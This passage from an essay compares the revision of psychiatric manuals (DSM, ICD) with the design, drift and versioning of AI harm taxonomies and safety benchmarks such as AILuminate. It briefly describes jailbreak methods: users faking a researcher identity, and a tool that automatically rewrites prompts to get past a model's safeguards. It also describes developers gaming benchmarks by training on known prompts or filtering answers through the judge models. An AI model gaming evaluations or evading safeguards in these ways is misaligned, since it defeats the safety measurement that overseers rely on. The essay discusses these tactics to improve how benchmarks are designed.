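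If people have a stake in the outcome, that is a reason to check their claims later, but they may also be the first to notice what a taxonomy lacks.

### Moving gender incongruence to another chapter

*Sexual orientation and gender identity* (Moleiro and Pinto, 2015) describes the reasons transgender people had both to reject a psychiatric diagnosis and to want one. A diagnosis adds to the heavy stigma they already face. But health systems pay for treatment based on diagnosis, so removing the diagnosis could cut people off from hormones and surgery.

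In DSM-5, the APA replaced "gender identity disorder" with "gender dysphoria", which applies only to people who are distressed. WHO had another option because the ICD covers all of medicine. In ICD-11, it renamed the diagnosis "gender incongruence" and moved it from the mental disorders chapter to a new one on sexual health. Doctors can still bill under the code, but it no longer classifies the patient as mentally ill.

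A 2016 study for WHO by Rebeca Robles and colleagues supported the move. They interviewed 250 transgender adults in Mexico City and found that rejection and violence predicted distress and difficulties in daily life much better than measures of gender incongruence did. The interviews relied on people's memories of adolescence, so they can't establish what caused the distress, but they count against the assumption that the incongruence itself caused it.

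A new chapter doesn't remove every problem. Moleiro and Pinto note that some patients tell clinicians the life story they think they must tell to get treatment. Chatbot users do the same when a refusal depends on who is asking. The current MLCommons safety test, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), includes prompts from users who falsely claim to be safety researchers.

Much like WHO's solution, the same test puts sexual content and specialised advice in a separate group of "contextual" hazards, which a company can leave out if they don't apply to its product. The makers of an adult fiction service and a children's tutor can then use the same definition of sexual content without agreeing that it is always harmful.

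### Panel members' ties to drug companies

In 2006 Lisa Cosgrove and colleagues found that 56% of the 170 people on the DSM-IV panels had at least one financial link to a drug company, such as research funding or consulting fees. On the panels for mood disorders and for psychotic disorders, where drugs are a standard treatment, every member had one.

For DSM-5, the APA required members to disclose their industry ties and capped most industry income, but not research grants, at $10,000 a year. Cosgrove and the bioethicist Sheldon Krimsky reported in 2012 that 69% of the DSM-5 task force still had ties. In 2024, a team including Cosgrove used a US government database to check 92 American doctors who had worked on DSM-5-TR, and found that drug and device companies had paid 60% of them a total of about $14 million.

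None of these studies shows that a payment changed a diagnosis. Companies tend to hire leading experts, and the APA wants them too, so the overlap could arise without corruption. But readers can't tell a sound judgement from a biased one if they don't know who was paid. Disclosure alone still leaves the same people making the decisions, so one remedy is to let specialists with financial ties give evidence but not vote.

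### Whether avoiding harm may shape a category

The guidelines for DSM-5 asked anyone who proposed a new diagnosis to consider whether it might do patients more harm than good. The psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi objected that definitions should follow the science. Cooper defends the guidelines in *First do no harm?* Her argument has four steps:

1. The evidence often leaves a choice open. It may not determine where to put a threshold on a continuous scale, whether to split a disorder in two, or what to call it. Choosing the least harmful option then costs nothing in accuracy, and Ghaemi accepts this much.
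2. Sometimes the two aims seem to conflict. The evidence might favour looser criteria for a disorder that doctors already overdiagnose and treat with dangerous drugs. The experts can't leave that problem to others, because only they know enough to foresee some of the harm.
3. Looking at the details often removes the conflict. Collectors can wipe out a rare snake once a scientific paper gives its location. The discoverers of a Tanzanian viper therefore published only a rough location, offered the details to researchers and planned to supply the pet trade with snakes bred in captivity. Psychiatrists can similarly publish strict criteria for clinics and looser ones for research.
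4. If a real conflict remains, avoiding harm can take priority. Most people think it right to lie to a Nazi who asks where Jews are hiding. If such a regime were using a manual to find patients to kill, its editors could rightly leave out a scientifically sound new subtype of schizophrenia.

Ghaemi replies that sacrificing science to practical concerns harms patients in the long run, because researchers need accurate categories to find better treatments. Predictions of harm are also unreliable. Field trials before DSM-IV suggested that changing the autism criteria and adding Asperger's disorder would have little effect on the number of diagnoses, but the number then rose enormously. Cooper answers that some effects are easy to predict, such as a lower threshold leading to more diagnoses. She adds that trying to foresee harm shows respect for patients even when the forecast is wrong. That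 respect would do little to comfort a patient harmed by a wrong forecast.

The Nazi example shows that accuracy doesn't always come first. It offers little guidance for ordinary revisions, where the expected harm is smaller and less certain. The third step is more useful there, and it applies well to AI. An incident database that left out a method of fraud to avoid teaching it to criminals would give misleading counts. The database could instead count the incidents and withhold the instructions for the fraud. Ghosh and colleagues do something similar by publishing their definitions but keeping the official test prompts secret, so that developers can't train a model to pass.

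Another part of Cooper's argument applies less well to AI. She isn't worried that bad values will distort the manual, because everyone in the DSM-5 debates broadly agreed about what counts as a harm, such as giving people drugs they don't need. There was no such agreement in 1973, and there is none about many AI categories today. Telling a policy team to minimise harm doesn't help if its members disagree about whether a satirical poem about a religion harms anyone.

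### Who decides for AI

While a diagnosis mainly affects the person who receives it, a harm category affects both the users whose requests a model refuses and the people its answers might hurt. These groups often want different things. Five kinds of decision-maker currently set harm categories.

**Company policy teams** have the most direct control. Since 2024, OpenAI has published its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. Cisco, as described earlier, keeps its detailed definitions private. At both companies, employees decide the categories, and their employer profits from the product. A user can complain about a refusal, but the company generally doesn't have to explain it or submit to an outside ruling.

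MLCommons lets anyone join the working group that writes its safety test, and the group chooses hazards by consensus, but most participants are researchers and engineers. For the first version, Vidgen and colleagues report weekly meetings of more than 100 people, but a few of the paper's authors did most of the work on the taxonomy. The later version's main authors include employees of Meta, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, which make models that such a test could grade. The later paper lists these affiliations on its first page, so readers can take them into account.

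A need for consensus may also shrink disputed categories. The first taxonomy listed elections as a separate category and gave election misinformation as an example of a heightened risk to society. The later version includes elections only as a kind of specialised advice, and an answer passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer. The group may have had other reasons for the change.

**Legislators** can impose a category on every company at once, as the EU has done with AI systems that undress people in photographs.

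**Public input exercises** collect the views of ordinary people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that they cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements, and that the researchers trained a model on those with support across opinion groups. Because this method drops the statements that divide people, it can't settle a contested category. The company also decides what to do with the results, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it surveyed over 1,000 people about its Model Spec and then chose which changes to make.

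**Participatory projects** give more power to a smaller group. For DisaBench, the test of disability harms described earlier, Kim and colleagues held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people. Disabled contributors could effectively veto any category they didn't recognise as a meaningful harm. But the organisers recruited participants through an employee network, which would miss most disabled people without jobs. To be included, a category also had to appear in the outputs of existing models. When two raters with experience of disability disagreed about an answer, someone else with expertise in attacking AI systems made the final decision.

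The choice of participants matters because each rater gave their highest harm ratings to categories close to their own disability. A panel without a blind member might have taken a blind user's cooking question less seriously.

| Who decides | What outsiders can read | How they can object | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Model Spec | Send feedback | Employees |
| MLCommons | Definitions and a tenth of the practice prompts | Join the working group | Mostly researchers and engineers |
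| EU legislators | The law and the earlier drafts | Complain to a regulator, or challenge a fine in court | Elected members and national governments |
| Anthropic's 2023 exercise | The method and the resulting rules | Vote or propose statements while it ran | About 1,000 Americans |
| DisaBench | The categories, but not the raters' labels | Contributors could veto categories | Over 100 disabled people and Microsoft staff |

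Only the EU offers an appeal to someone independent of the people who wrote the rule. None of the five deliberately brings together people whose requests a model refuses and people its answers might hurt, and gives both groups a say in the final decision. The APA's panels at least brought psychiatrists together with the people they classified, though only the psychiatrists could vote.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

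In early 2026 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. The EU's ban on AI "nudifier" apps followed the resulting outrage, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The EU's existing Digital Services Act covers platforms such as X, where Grok was available, but may not cover a separate nudification app, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

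The European Commission had already proposed changes to the EU's AI Act in November 2025, but they did not include a ban of this kind. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban took effect on 2 December.

Jarovsky quotes the wording in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The law prohibits systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to a developer in either of two situations:

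- The system's purpose is to produce such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, and the developer hasn't added adequate safeguards.

A business that uses somebody else's system breaks the rule only if it uses the system for that purpose. Edits that don't expose more of the person are exempt. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

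This category is more precise than most of the AI definitions discussed so far. It has an inclusion rule, an exemption and a test for general-purpose models that could be misused, but it leaves hard cases. A fake picture of a colleague in a tiny bikini may be humiliating without showing intimate parts, and "adequate" safeguards will need a standard. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies have to comply before the final guidance exists.

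Some legislators belonged to the group the ban protects. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography", including about one in six of the women. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Pages linked another 22 members' names to a nudification tool, and some of the other results may never have led to any image.

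Shultz and colleagues support the ban but want it to cover those linking pages and the misuse of open-weight models. Their audit came out after the law passed, so it can't have influenced the vote, but it suggests why this category met little resistance. The victims were easy to identify, some of them sat in Parliament, and few people would publicly defend the apps, whereas most disputed categories have respectable supporters on both sides.

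### Should contempt for political opponents count as hate speech?

Hate speech is one such category. The MLCommons definition (Ghosh and colleagues) makes an answer unacceptable if it demeans or dehumanises people because of their "sensitive, personal characteristics". It expressly permits contempt based on profession, criminal history or political affiliation. A model can therefore call a party's voters vermin and still pass the hate test, as long as the answer breaks no other rule.

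People who would add political affiliation can point to Indonesia, where the army and its allies killed at least 500,000 people in 1965 and 1966, mostly as alleged communists. Dehumanising language can help lead to such killings whether the group is ethnic or political, and a model can write many versions of a dehumanising message in the time a person takes to write one. In Northern Ireland, a text attacking "unionists" or "nationalists" is usually also about Protestants or Catholics, so a user could avoid a rule that omits political affiliation by changing one word. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already prohibits discrimination on grounds of political opinion.

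Opponents of including political affiliation argue that parties seek power over other people, so citizens need to be able to attack them harshly. A rule against demeaning people for their politics would protect members of a Nazi party. Raters would also have to separate contempt from criticism on the subject where their own opinions are strongest. If the model refused more jokes about one party than another, users would reasonably suspect bias. Governments could also exploit the category, as the Chinese rules against "subverting state power" in AIR 2024 suggest. Threats, incitement to violence and lies about named people already fall under other categories.

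Spitzer's argument from consistency causes problems both for people who want to list political affiliation as a protected characteristic and for people who don't. If it belongs on the list because people have been killed for it, then so does profession in countries where gangs murder journalists. If it doesn't belong because people choose their politics, then religion is also doubtful, since people convert, yet nearly every hate speech policy includes religion.

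The two sides are also partly thinking of different texts. Supporters of the wider rule worry about answers that call people "vermin", while opponents worry that it would also forbid calling them "idiots". The MLCommons definition mentions both demeaning and dehumanising people, so a builder could forbid answers that *dehumanise* people for their politics but allow answers that only *demean* them. This would allow satire and insults but forbid the Indonesian propaganda. The builder would still have to decide whether a user may call Nazis vermin, which no field trial can settle.

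A trial can show whether raters apply the rule evenly. The builder writes 100 texts about political groups, copies each one with a rival party's name swapped in, and gives the texts to raters who support different parties. No rater sees both versions of a text. If the raters flag "vermin" more often when it refers to their own side, the rule isn't ready. If they apply it evenly, the builder can publish it with the ruling on Nazis, the reasons for the ruling and the names of the people who made it.

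## Keeping a taxonomy sound once it is in use

Publishing a definition doesn't fix how people will use it. At the New York State Psychiatric Institute, clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia in 28% of a sample of patients from 1932–1941 and in 77% of a sample from 1947–1956. Kuriansky, Deming and Gurland (1974) had other psychiatrists diagnose the same cases again, 64 from each decade:

| Who made the diagnosis | 1932–1941 | 1947–1956 |
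|---|---|---|
| The hospital's clinicians at the time | 28% | 77% |
| 16 American-trained psychiatrists, later | 42% | 47% |
| One British-trained psychiatrist, later | 31% | 19% |

If the patients had changed as much as the hospital's diagnoses did, the later psychiatrists should have found a steep rise too. The American-trained group found only a small one. With so few cases, the true increase could still have been about 20 percentage points, but not 49. Much of the change must have come from the hospital's clinicians starting to use the diagnosis more broadly.

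Kuriansky and colleagues suggest that the patients may also have changed, with the hospital seeing fewer unmistakable cases of schizophrenia and more ambiguous ones. A psychiatrist with a narrow idea of the illness would then diagnose it less often, and one with a broad idea more often. The British-trained psychiatrist's figures fit this explanation, but a fall from 20 cases to 12 could also be chance.

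Harm labels can drift in the same way when annotators change, and if the rater is a model, the change can happen overnight. Berlin and Swanda found that two leading models given the same short definition of harassment can disagree about more conversations than involve harassment. A developer who switched from one model to the other could therefore see a jump in measured harassment even if users' behavior stayed the same. A detailed definition makes such a jump much less likely.

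A builder can check for drift by repeating the New York study on a small scale. Every few months, the current raters label a fixed set of old cases, mixed in with new ones so that nobody recognises them. If the share of harmful labels in the old set changes, the raters are judging harm differently than before. The set needs plenty of borderline cases, because raters seldom change their minds about the obvious ones.

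Some grading scales are designed to change. AILuminate, version 1.0 of the MLCommons safety test, grades a model by comparing its share of violating answers with that of a reference system based on the best small, open models. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time. A model with 1% violating answers is graded "Good" if the reference also has 1%, but "Poor" if the reference's share falls to 0.3%. Anyone who wants to track a model over several years should record the percentage as well as the grade.

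### Incentives and diagnostic inflation

Raters' habits can also change because a label brings money or help. A clinician whose patient needs treatment has a reason to choose a diagnosis that the insurer will pay for, and many patients are close enough to a diagnostic boundary that the clinician can do this honestly.

Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, has argued that the manual unintentionally contributed to three false epidemics among children: ADHD, autism and childhood bipolar disorder. Frances blames drug marketing, and schools that gave extra help only to children with a diagnosis. Visits to American doctors' offices by young people diagnosed with bipolar disorder rose about fortyfold between 1994–95 and 2002–03, although DSM-IV's editors, by Frances's account, had rejected a proposal to add separate criteria for children.

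New editions of the DSM don't seem to loosen the criteria for existing disorders on average, although critics often claim that each one does. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that the concept of mental disorder had spread to new kinds of problem and to milder ones (Haslam (2016), in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*). He later helped to test whether it had spread to milder ones. Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, pooled 123 studies that had each diagnosed the same people under two consecutive editions. They divided the later rate by the earlier one, so if 10% of a group had a disorder under the old criteria and 15% under the new, the ratio would be 1.5. The average of 476 such ratios was 1.0, according to *Kaleidoscope* (2020), a journal column that concluded that changes in how common disorders appear to be don't generally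 come from changes in the criteria.

Even with an average of 1.0, diagnoses of some disorders may have risen while others fell. *The DSM*, a critical review, cites a potential increase of up to 28% for some diagnoses under DSM-5. *Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness* examined every change to the criteria for 81 disorders and found that the criteria for 63% of the disorders became more inclusive. That study assessed who could qualify for a diagnosis in theory, while Fabiano and Haslam counted the people who actually qualified. Both results can be right if many of the looser criteria add few people.

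The method also can't detect growth through new disorders. Haslam and Fabiano accept in *The pathologization of normality?* that such growth has happened, but how much it matters is disputed. According to *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, Mark Zimmerman and Spitzer thought the increase came almost entirely from dividing known problems more finely. Critics think the new diagnoses turned ordinary behaviour into illness. Counting categories can't settle this for psychiatry or for AI, since a harm taxonomy can grow from 20 categories to 60 and still cover exactly the same requests.

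This evidence doesn't refute Frances's account of childhood bipolar disorder. Fabiano and Haslam compared different criteria on the same patients, but the surge in diagnoses came from doctors applying much the same criteria to many more children. A taxonomy builder who keeps the wording strict still has to watch how raters apply it once a label has consequences.

Companies that sell AI moderation systems have a reason to define harm narrowly, because customers disable a system that blocks too many legitimate conversations, as Berlin and Swanda note. Model developers benefit from lenient safety tests, because buyers may use the grades to choose a model. MLCommons tries to limit this benefit. Under rules that Vidgen and colleagues set out, a company that advertises a result may not then change the tested system's weights, instructions or safety features, and a violation can lead to a permanent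 ban.

Inside a company, annotators are most likely to change how they apply a label when it starts to trigger a new consequence. If they learn that a harassment label now suspends the user's account, for example, they may start to reserve it for the worst cases. If a second group labels a sample without knowing about the suspensions, a growing gap between the two groups' labels would reveal the effect.

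### Labels that change what they describe

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a further complication, which he called the looping effect. When experts define a kind of person, the people they classify, unlike quarks, can learn about the label. Doctors, families and officials also begin to treat them accordingly. Some of these people then think and behave differently, until the definition no longer fits and the experts have to revise it.

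Multiple personality was one of Hacking's main examples. Doctors reported few cases before the 1970s. As books, television and therapists spread the idea, many more people received the diagnosis, and each reported far more personalities than earlier patients had. A psychiatrist who defined the disorder from the new patients would have been describing something the diagnosis had helped create.

People who write requests to a chatbot can learn what gets refused and change their wording. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tool from the company PRISM Eval that automatically rewrites prompts to get past a model's safeguards. In early tests, the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one model often did worse on another, so the tool was adapting the prompts to each model's particular defences. Harmless users adapt as well, for instance by explaining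 that they are nurses or novelists. Over time, such explanations become weaker evidence of who is asking.

Developers adapt to tests. MLCommons published every prompt in version 0.5 of its benchmark, while warning that models might learn the answers. For version 1.0, it kept the official prompts secret, held others in reserve to rotate in later, and concealed which models judge the answers. A developer who knew the judges could use them as a filter and get a perfect score without making the model perfectly safe. MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so if a model did much better on the practice prompts, its developer had probably trained on them.

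The comparison with Hacking is loose because his patients mostly accepted their label and came to fit it, whereas a scammer who rewords a request is trying to avoid one. The builder's best response is to define a category by what the answer would help somebody do, since a disguised request for a phishing email still produces a phishing email. A category based on suspicious words would need a new rule for every evasion. Under either definition, a developer can still train a model to do well on a benchmark's known prompts, so the benchmark needs fresh ones.

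### When others copy the categories

Copying can turn a provisional choice into a standard. Spitzer said a depression diagnosis required five of nine symptoms because four "seemed like not enough" and six "seemed like too much", as Aftab recalls in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026). Researchers and insurers around the world then adopted the rule, and the PHQ-9, a common questionnaire, covers the same nine symptoms. Changing the number now would disrupt research and insurance as well as the manual.

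HarmBench, the set of harmful prompts that Berlin and Swanda used, has a similar history. It sorts its prompts into seven categories, but neither the paper nor the public code gives rules for separating them, so users have to infer the boundaries from the examples. Two popular tools that test models by attacking them have still adopted the set. Promptfoo offers it as a plug-in with all seven categories, and Garak uses its prompts in one attack and an altered version of them in another.

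Overlapping categories do little damage if a tester only wants a supply of difficult prompts. They cause problems when someone reports that a filter catches 95% of "illegal" content and only 70% of "cybercrime", because nobody can say whether a request for stolen passwords belongs in the first group or the second. Two products' scores may then differ because of category boundaries that neither company chose.

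People also keep using old copies of a taxonomy after the original changes. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses a list of categories from the first MLCommons taxonomy and has a separate category for elections, which MLCommons has since merged into specialised advice. The taxonomy's builders can't recall old copies, but they can put the version number and the boundary rules in the same file as the labels, so that anyone who copies the labels gets the rules too.

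### When to revise and how to number the result

All of this gives builders reasons to revise a taxonomy, but revision also causes problems. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* lists the drawbacks that Jablensky and Kendell saw in any change of definition. A change confuses clinicians, leaves them unsure whether earlier research still applies, and forces researchers to rewrite their interviews and scoring programs. Too many changes can also discredit the whole classification.

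How soon to revise a taxonomy depends on what it is for. If a live filter is blocking advice for stalking victims, the developer should correct the rule that day. The developer of a benchmark can collect proposed changes and release them together once a year, since a benchmark is valuable for comparing results over time. In both cases, the developer should record the reasons for each change. Wakefield complains that the DSM-5 revision left no adequate public record of why its editors made their changes, which makes those decisions hard for later scholars to assess.

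Users should also be able to tell from the version number how the labels have changed. The APA replaced the Roman numeral in "DSM-V" with a 5, partly to signal a break with earlier editions, according to Surís and colleagues. The new style also allowed for a 5.1, but the APA named its 2022 revision DSM-5-TR.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a fuller record for AI systems. In its example of a health assistant, each entry gives a date, the type of change, the hazard involved, the affected parts and a link to any incident report. But it classes a stronger safeguard against medical disinformation as "minor", the same type as an adjustment for speed. A harm taxonomy would do better to classify changes by their effect on labels, as in this scheme for the covert tracking category:

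| Effect on existing labels | Example | Version |
|---|---|---|
| None | A clearer sentence about what a tracker is | 2.3.0 becomes 2.3.1 |
| Some cases change | A ruling on the daughter whose father has dementia | 2.3.1 becomes 2.4.0 |
| Old and new totals no longer match | Phone software and car trackers become separate categories | 2.4.0 becomes 3.0.0 |

The builder has to relabel a sample before choosing the number, because a sentence meant only to clarify a rule may change many labels.

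MLCommons requires anyone who publishes a score to name the version it came from, and to state that scores from a retired version are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision making". Researchers may still publish new results from a retired version if they also report results from the current one.

### Counting the same deaths under two classifications

Health statisticians have a well-tested way to keep trends usable through a revision. When the United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for deaths in 1999, some causes of death seemed to become more or less common overnight. To measure how much of this came from the new rules, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, which coders had already classified under ICD-9, and classified them again under ICD-10. For each cause,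 they calculated:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new classification / deaths under the old classification

| Cause | Ratio | Change in number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 1.1949 | 17,791 became 21,258 |
| Viral hepatitis | 0.8343 | 1,346 became 1,123 |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 | 8,841 fewer |

The ratio alone isn't enough. The drop for heart disease was only 1.4%, but it moved more deaths than the other two changes combined. A ratio of exactly 1 can also be misleading, because it only means that as many deaths entered the category as left it.

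Many of the changes came from the rules for choosing between causes, not from the definitions. A death certificate often lists several conditions, but the statistics count only the underlying cause. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as the result of another illness more often than ICD-9 did, so pneumonia is counted less often as the underlying cause. Changing a harm taxonomy's priority rule for mixed cases will also change its totals, even if the definitions stay the same.

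A statistician applies a ratio by multiplying the old figure by it. Suppose a state recorded 1,000 deaths from septicaemia in 1998 and 1,150 in 1999 (invented numbers). Under the new rules, the 1998 figure would have been about 1,195, so deaths from septicaemia fell by about 4%, even though the recorded figures show a 15% rise. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Comparing Causes of Death between Years* shows the actual and adjusted figures side by side, so readers can see how much the adjustment matters.

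CDC's *Health, United States* warns that correcting with a national ratio may not suit a particular age group, race or sex, because groups differ in what they die of. Countries may differ too, and Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* reports that Canada ran its own study on its 1999 deaths.

The American sample also left out many of the hardest cases. Software did most of the recoding but rejected about 20% of that year's deaths, more than 450,000, and people had recoded only 13,703 of these in time for the sample. The rejected records included rare causes, maternal deaths and complications of surgery. Anderson and colleagues published no ratio where they had too little data. A builder who uses a model to relabel old conversations should likewise report how many the model couldn't process and what those had in common.

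### From MLCommons version 0.5 to AILuminate

The MLCommons taxonomy went from 13 categories in version 0.5 to 12 in AILuminate. The change in the total is small, but several kinds of content moved, appeared or disappeared:

| Content | Version 0.5 | AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | A category of its own | Part of specialised advice |
| Psychological abuse | Outside violent crimes, and not listed under another crime | Listed under non-violent crimes |
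| Hacking | Not listed | Listed under non-violent crimes |
| Cruelty to animals | Not listed | Listed under violent crimes |
| Prostitution | Listed under sex-related crimes | Not listed |
| Dangerous online challenges | Listed under self-harm | Not listed |

The newer definitions cover emotional abuse of a partner, which earlier ones left out. Their lists are only examples, so unlisted content isn't necessarily allowed.

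A table converting old categories to new ones would mislabel some cases. For example, AILuminate's rule on specialised advice doesn't cover everything about elections. Moving every "elections" case into specialised advice would mislabel an invented story about stuffed ballot boxes, which concerns an election but contains no advice. Someone has to reread cases like this.

The newer test also collects less information than a future revision might need. Its annotators decide only whether an answer breaks any rule, and the benchmark assigns the violation to the category of the prompt. If a prompt about defamation produces instructions for fraud, the violation is counted as defamation, a problem Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. If MLCommons later splits a category, it may have to relabel the answers. If annotators had recorded which rules each answer broke, it could recalculate some of the totals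 from the existing labels.

No comparability ratio could connect the two versions' scores, because MLCommons changed nearly everything else as well. Version 0.5 tested seven categories with 43,090 prompts built from templates, while the official AILuminate test has 12,000 newly written prompts covering all 12 categories. Little was lost, because MLCommons ran version 0.5 as a trial, withheld the models' names and warned people not to rely on it. MLCommons still uses the 12 categories, and kept them for a draft test of how much a model's safety declines under attack. That decline would be hard to interpret if the definitions had changed between the ordinary test and the test under attack.

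### How a redefinition can look like progress

Suppose a benchmark has 12,000 prompts and at first fails any answer that gives specific medical, legal or financial advice. Its makers then adopt AILuminate's rule, which passes such advice if it includes a disclaimer. The numbers in this example are invented.

Release 1 of a model gives 360 violating answers under the old definition. Of these, 230 are specialised advice, and 180 of those 230 include a disclaimer. The new definition no longer counts the 180 answers with disclaimers, so the total falls to 180 and the violation rate falls from 3.0% to 1.5%, although the model hasn't changed.

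The developer then publishes release 2, which gives 210 violating answers under the new definition. Compared with the 360 in the last published report, that looks like a 42% improvement. Scoring both releases under both definitions shows the opposite:

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | 360 | 180 |
| Release 2 | 400 | 210 |
| Change | 11% more violations | 17% more violations |

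The grade can mislead in the same way. Suppose the reference system gave 200 violating answers under the old definition and release 1 gave 1.8 times as many, which AILuminate grades as "Fair". Under the new definition, release 2 gives 210 violating answers and the reference gives 100, so the correct ratio is 2.1 and the grade is still "Fair". If the makers forget to rescore the reference, they will divide 210 by the old 200, get 1.05, and raise the grade to "Good".

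The new rule may well be better, since a model that refuses every question about medicine isn't much use, but it is a mistake to present the rule's effect as an improvement in the model. It is also a mistake to apply the overall comparability ratio of 0.5 to every category, because the ratio is 50 / 230, or about 0.22, for specialised advice and 1 for everything else.

A builder can preserve a trend through a revision as follows:

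1. Freeze the old definition, the instructions to raters and, if a model does the labelling, the model and its settings.
2. Draw a sample from before the change. Take many cases that either definition is likely to flag and a smaller random share of the rest, then weight the results to match real use.
3. Have the same raters label every case under both definitions, in random order. If different people apply each definition, the ratio will also include the differences between them.
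4. Publish a table showing how many cases moved from each old label to each new one, along with the ratio and its margin of error for each category.
5. Keep labelling a sample of new cases under the old definition for a while, because the ratio can change as users do.
6. Show old scores, adjusted scores and new scores together, with a visible break in any graph.

### The APA's plan for a continually updated manual

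The APA now wants to revise the DSM in smaller steps. In January 2026 a committee chaired by the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo published five papers on the manual's future. It proposes renaming the manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, and organising an assessment into four parts, which the American Psychiatric Association describes as:

- contextual factors, such as poverty, stage of life, and how well the patient functions
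- biomarkers and other biological factors
- diagnoses, at different levels of detail and severity
- features that cut across diagnoses, such as anxiety

In Psychiatric Times, Aftab repeats the committee's example of a patient with prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and alcohol use disorder. The record would also include a low income, a threatened job, abuse in childhood, irritable bowel syndrome, an overactive amygdala on a brain scan, and anxiety that doesn't need its own diagnosis. A clinician who knew less about the patient could record a broad category, such as trauma-related disorder, and fill in the details later. People who code AI incidents from short news reports could likewise record "fraud" when they can't tell what kind it was.

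The APA has typically revised the manual about every 15 years. The next version will be "a living document" online, according to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*. Nitin Gogtay, a vice chair of the committee, argues that the slow printed editions can delay the use of new discoveries. The committee proposes regular rounds in which people submit improvements and reviewers judge them by published criteria, but it hasn't set a strict timeline.

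Aftab welcomes the redesign but has objections. The four parts have no place for psychological factors, such as personality traits or how a patient forms relationships, although therapists use these to plan treatment. The manual would still not explain how each part of the assessment should affect treatment. Broad categories could end up like "unspecified", a label that clinicians need constantly but treat as second-rate. Aftab also wants the APA to explain its thresholds. The APA reportedly set the 12-month requirement for prolonged grief higher than the research supported, to avoid a public backlash.

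Clinicians may also ignore the new parts. DSM-5 already offered scales for symptoms that cut across diagnoses, but put them in a section that many readers regarded as optional. The committee admits that even short questionnaires about functioning and quality of life may be impractical in many clinics, and making them essential won't give doctors more time to use them.

Continual updating also makes it harder to compare diagnoses made at different times. A drug trial can take three years to recruit patients, and if the criteria for depression change twice during recruitment, the first and last patients may not meet the same definition. Insurers and courts would also need to know which wording applied on a given day. Small revisions are easier to adopt than a new edition, but each one needs a date, a permanent copy and, if it changes who qualifies for a diagnosis, its own comparability study.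 Fixed release dates would reduce that work, even if people can propose changes at any time.

### Whether cheap relabelling makes revision free

Models remove one of the largest costs of revising a harm taxonomy. Berlin and Swanda argue that retraining annotators after every change costs too much, and a model that reads the definition doesn't need retraining. At their company, changing a definition also regenerates the instructions for models, the annotators' guidelines, the customer documentation and the tests. The American death records show the advantage of automation, since software recoded nearly two million of them and people recoded fewer than 14,000.

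Using a model to relabel conversations also makes comparability studies easier than they are in psychiatry, where psychiatrists can't re-interview the patients of 1975. A developer can apply the old and new definitions to the same million conversations, and do so again next month.

But developers have usually already used the old labels to build other systems. Unlike a classifier that reads the policy, an ordinary filter has to be retrained, and so does a chatbot that learned what to refuse from the old labels. A change takes the most work when the category determined what went into a model's training data. If Moonshot decided that its definition of cyberattack material had been too broad, it would have to restore the excluded documents and retrain at least part of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and people who had downloaded the original would still have it.

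Some comparisons between versions also become impossible. A company may have deleted old conversations to protect privacy, or kept only single messages when the new definition depends on the whole exchange. Outsiders who published scores under the old version may not have saved the models' answers. If the rater was a model that its vendor has since withdrawn, nobody can reproduce the old labels exactly. An open-weight rater avoids this problem because the builder can store a copy.

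Easy relabelling may even increase the total work, because it tempts teams to revise too often. A team that can change a definition in an afternoon may do so every week, and each change leaves customers, researchers and other developers with another version to reconcile. The team should count their work as part of the effort of each revision, along with the time its own people spend checking a sample of the changed labels.
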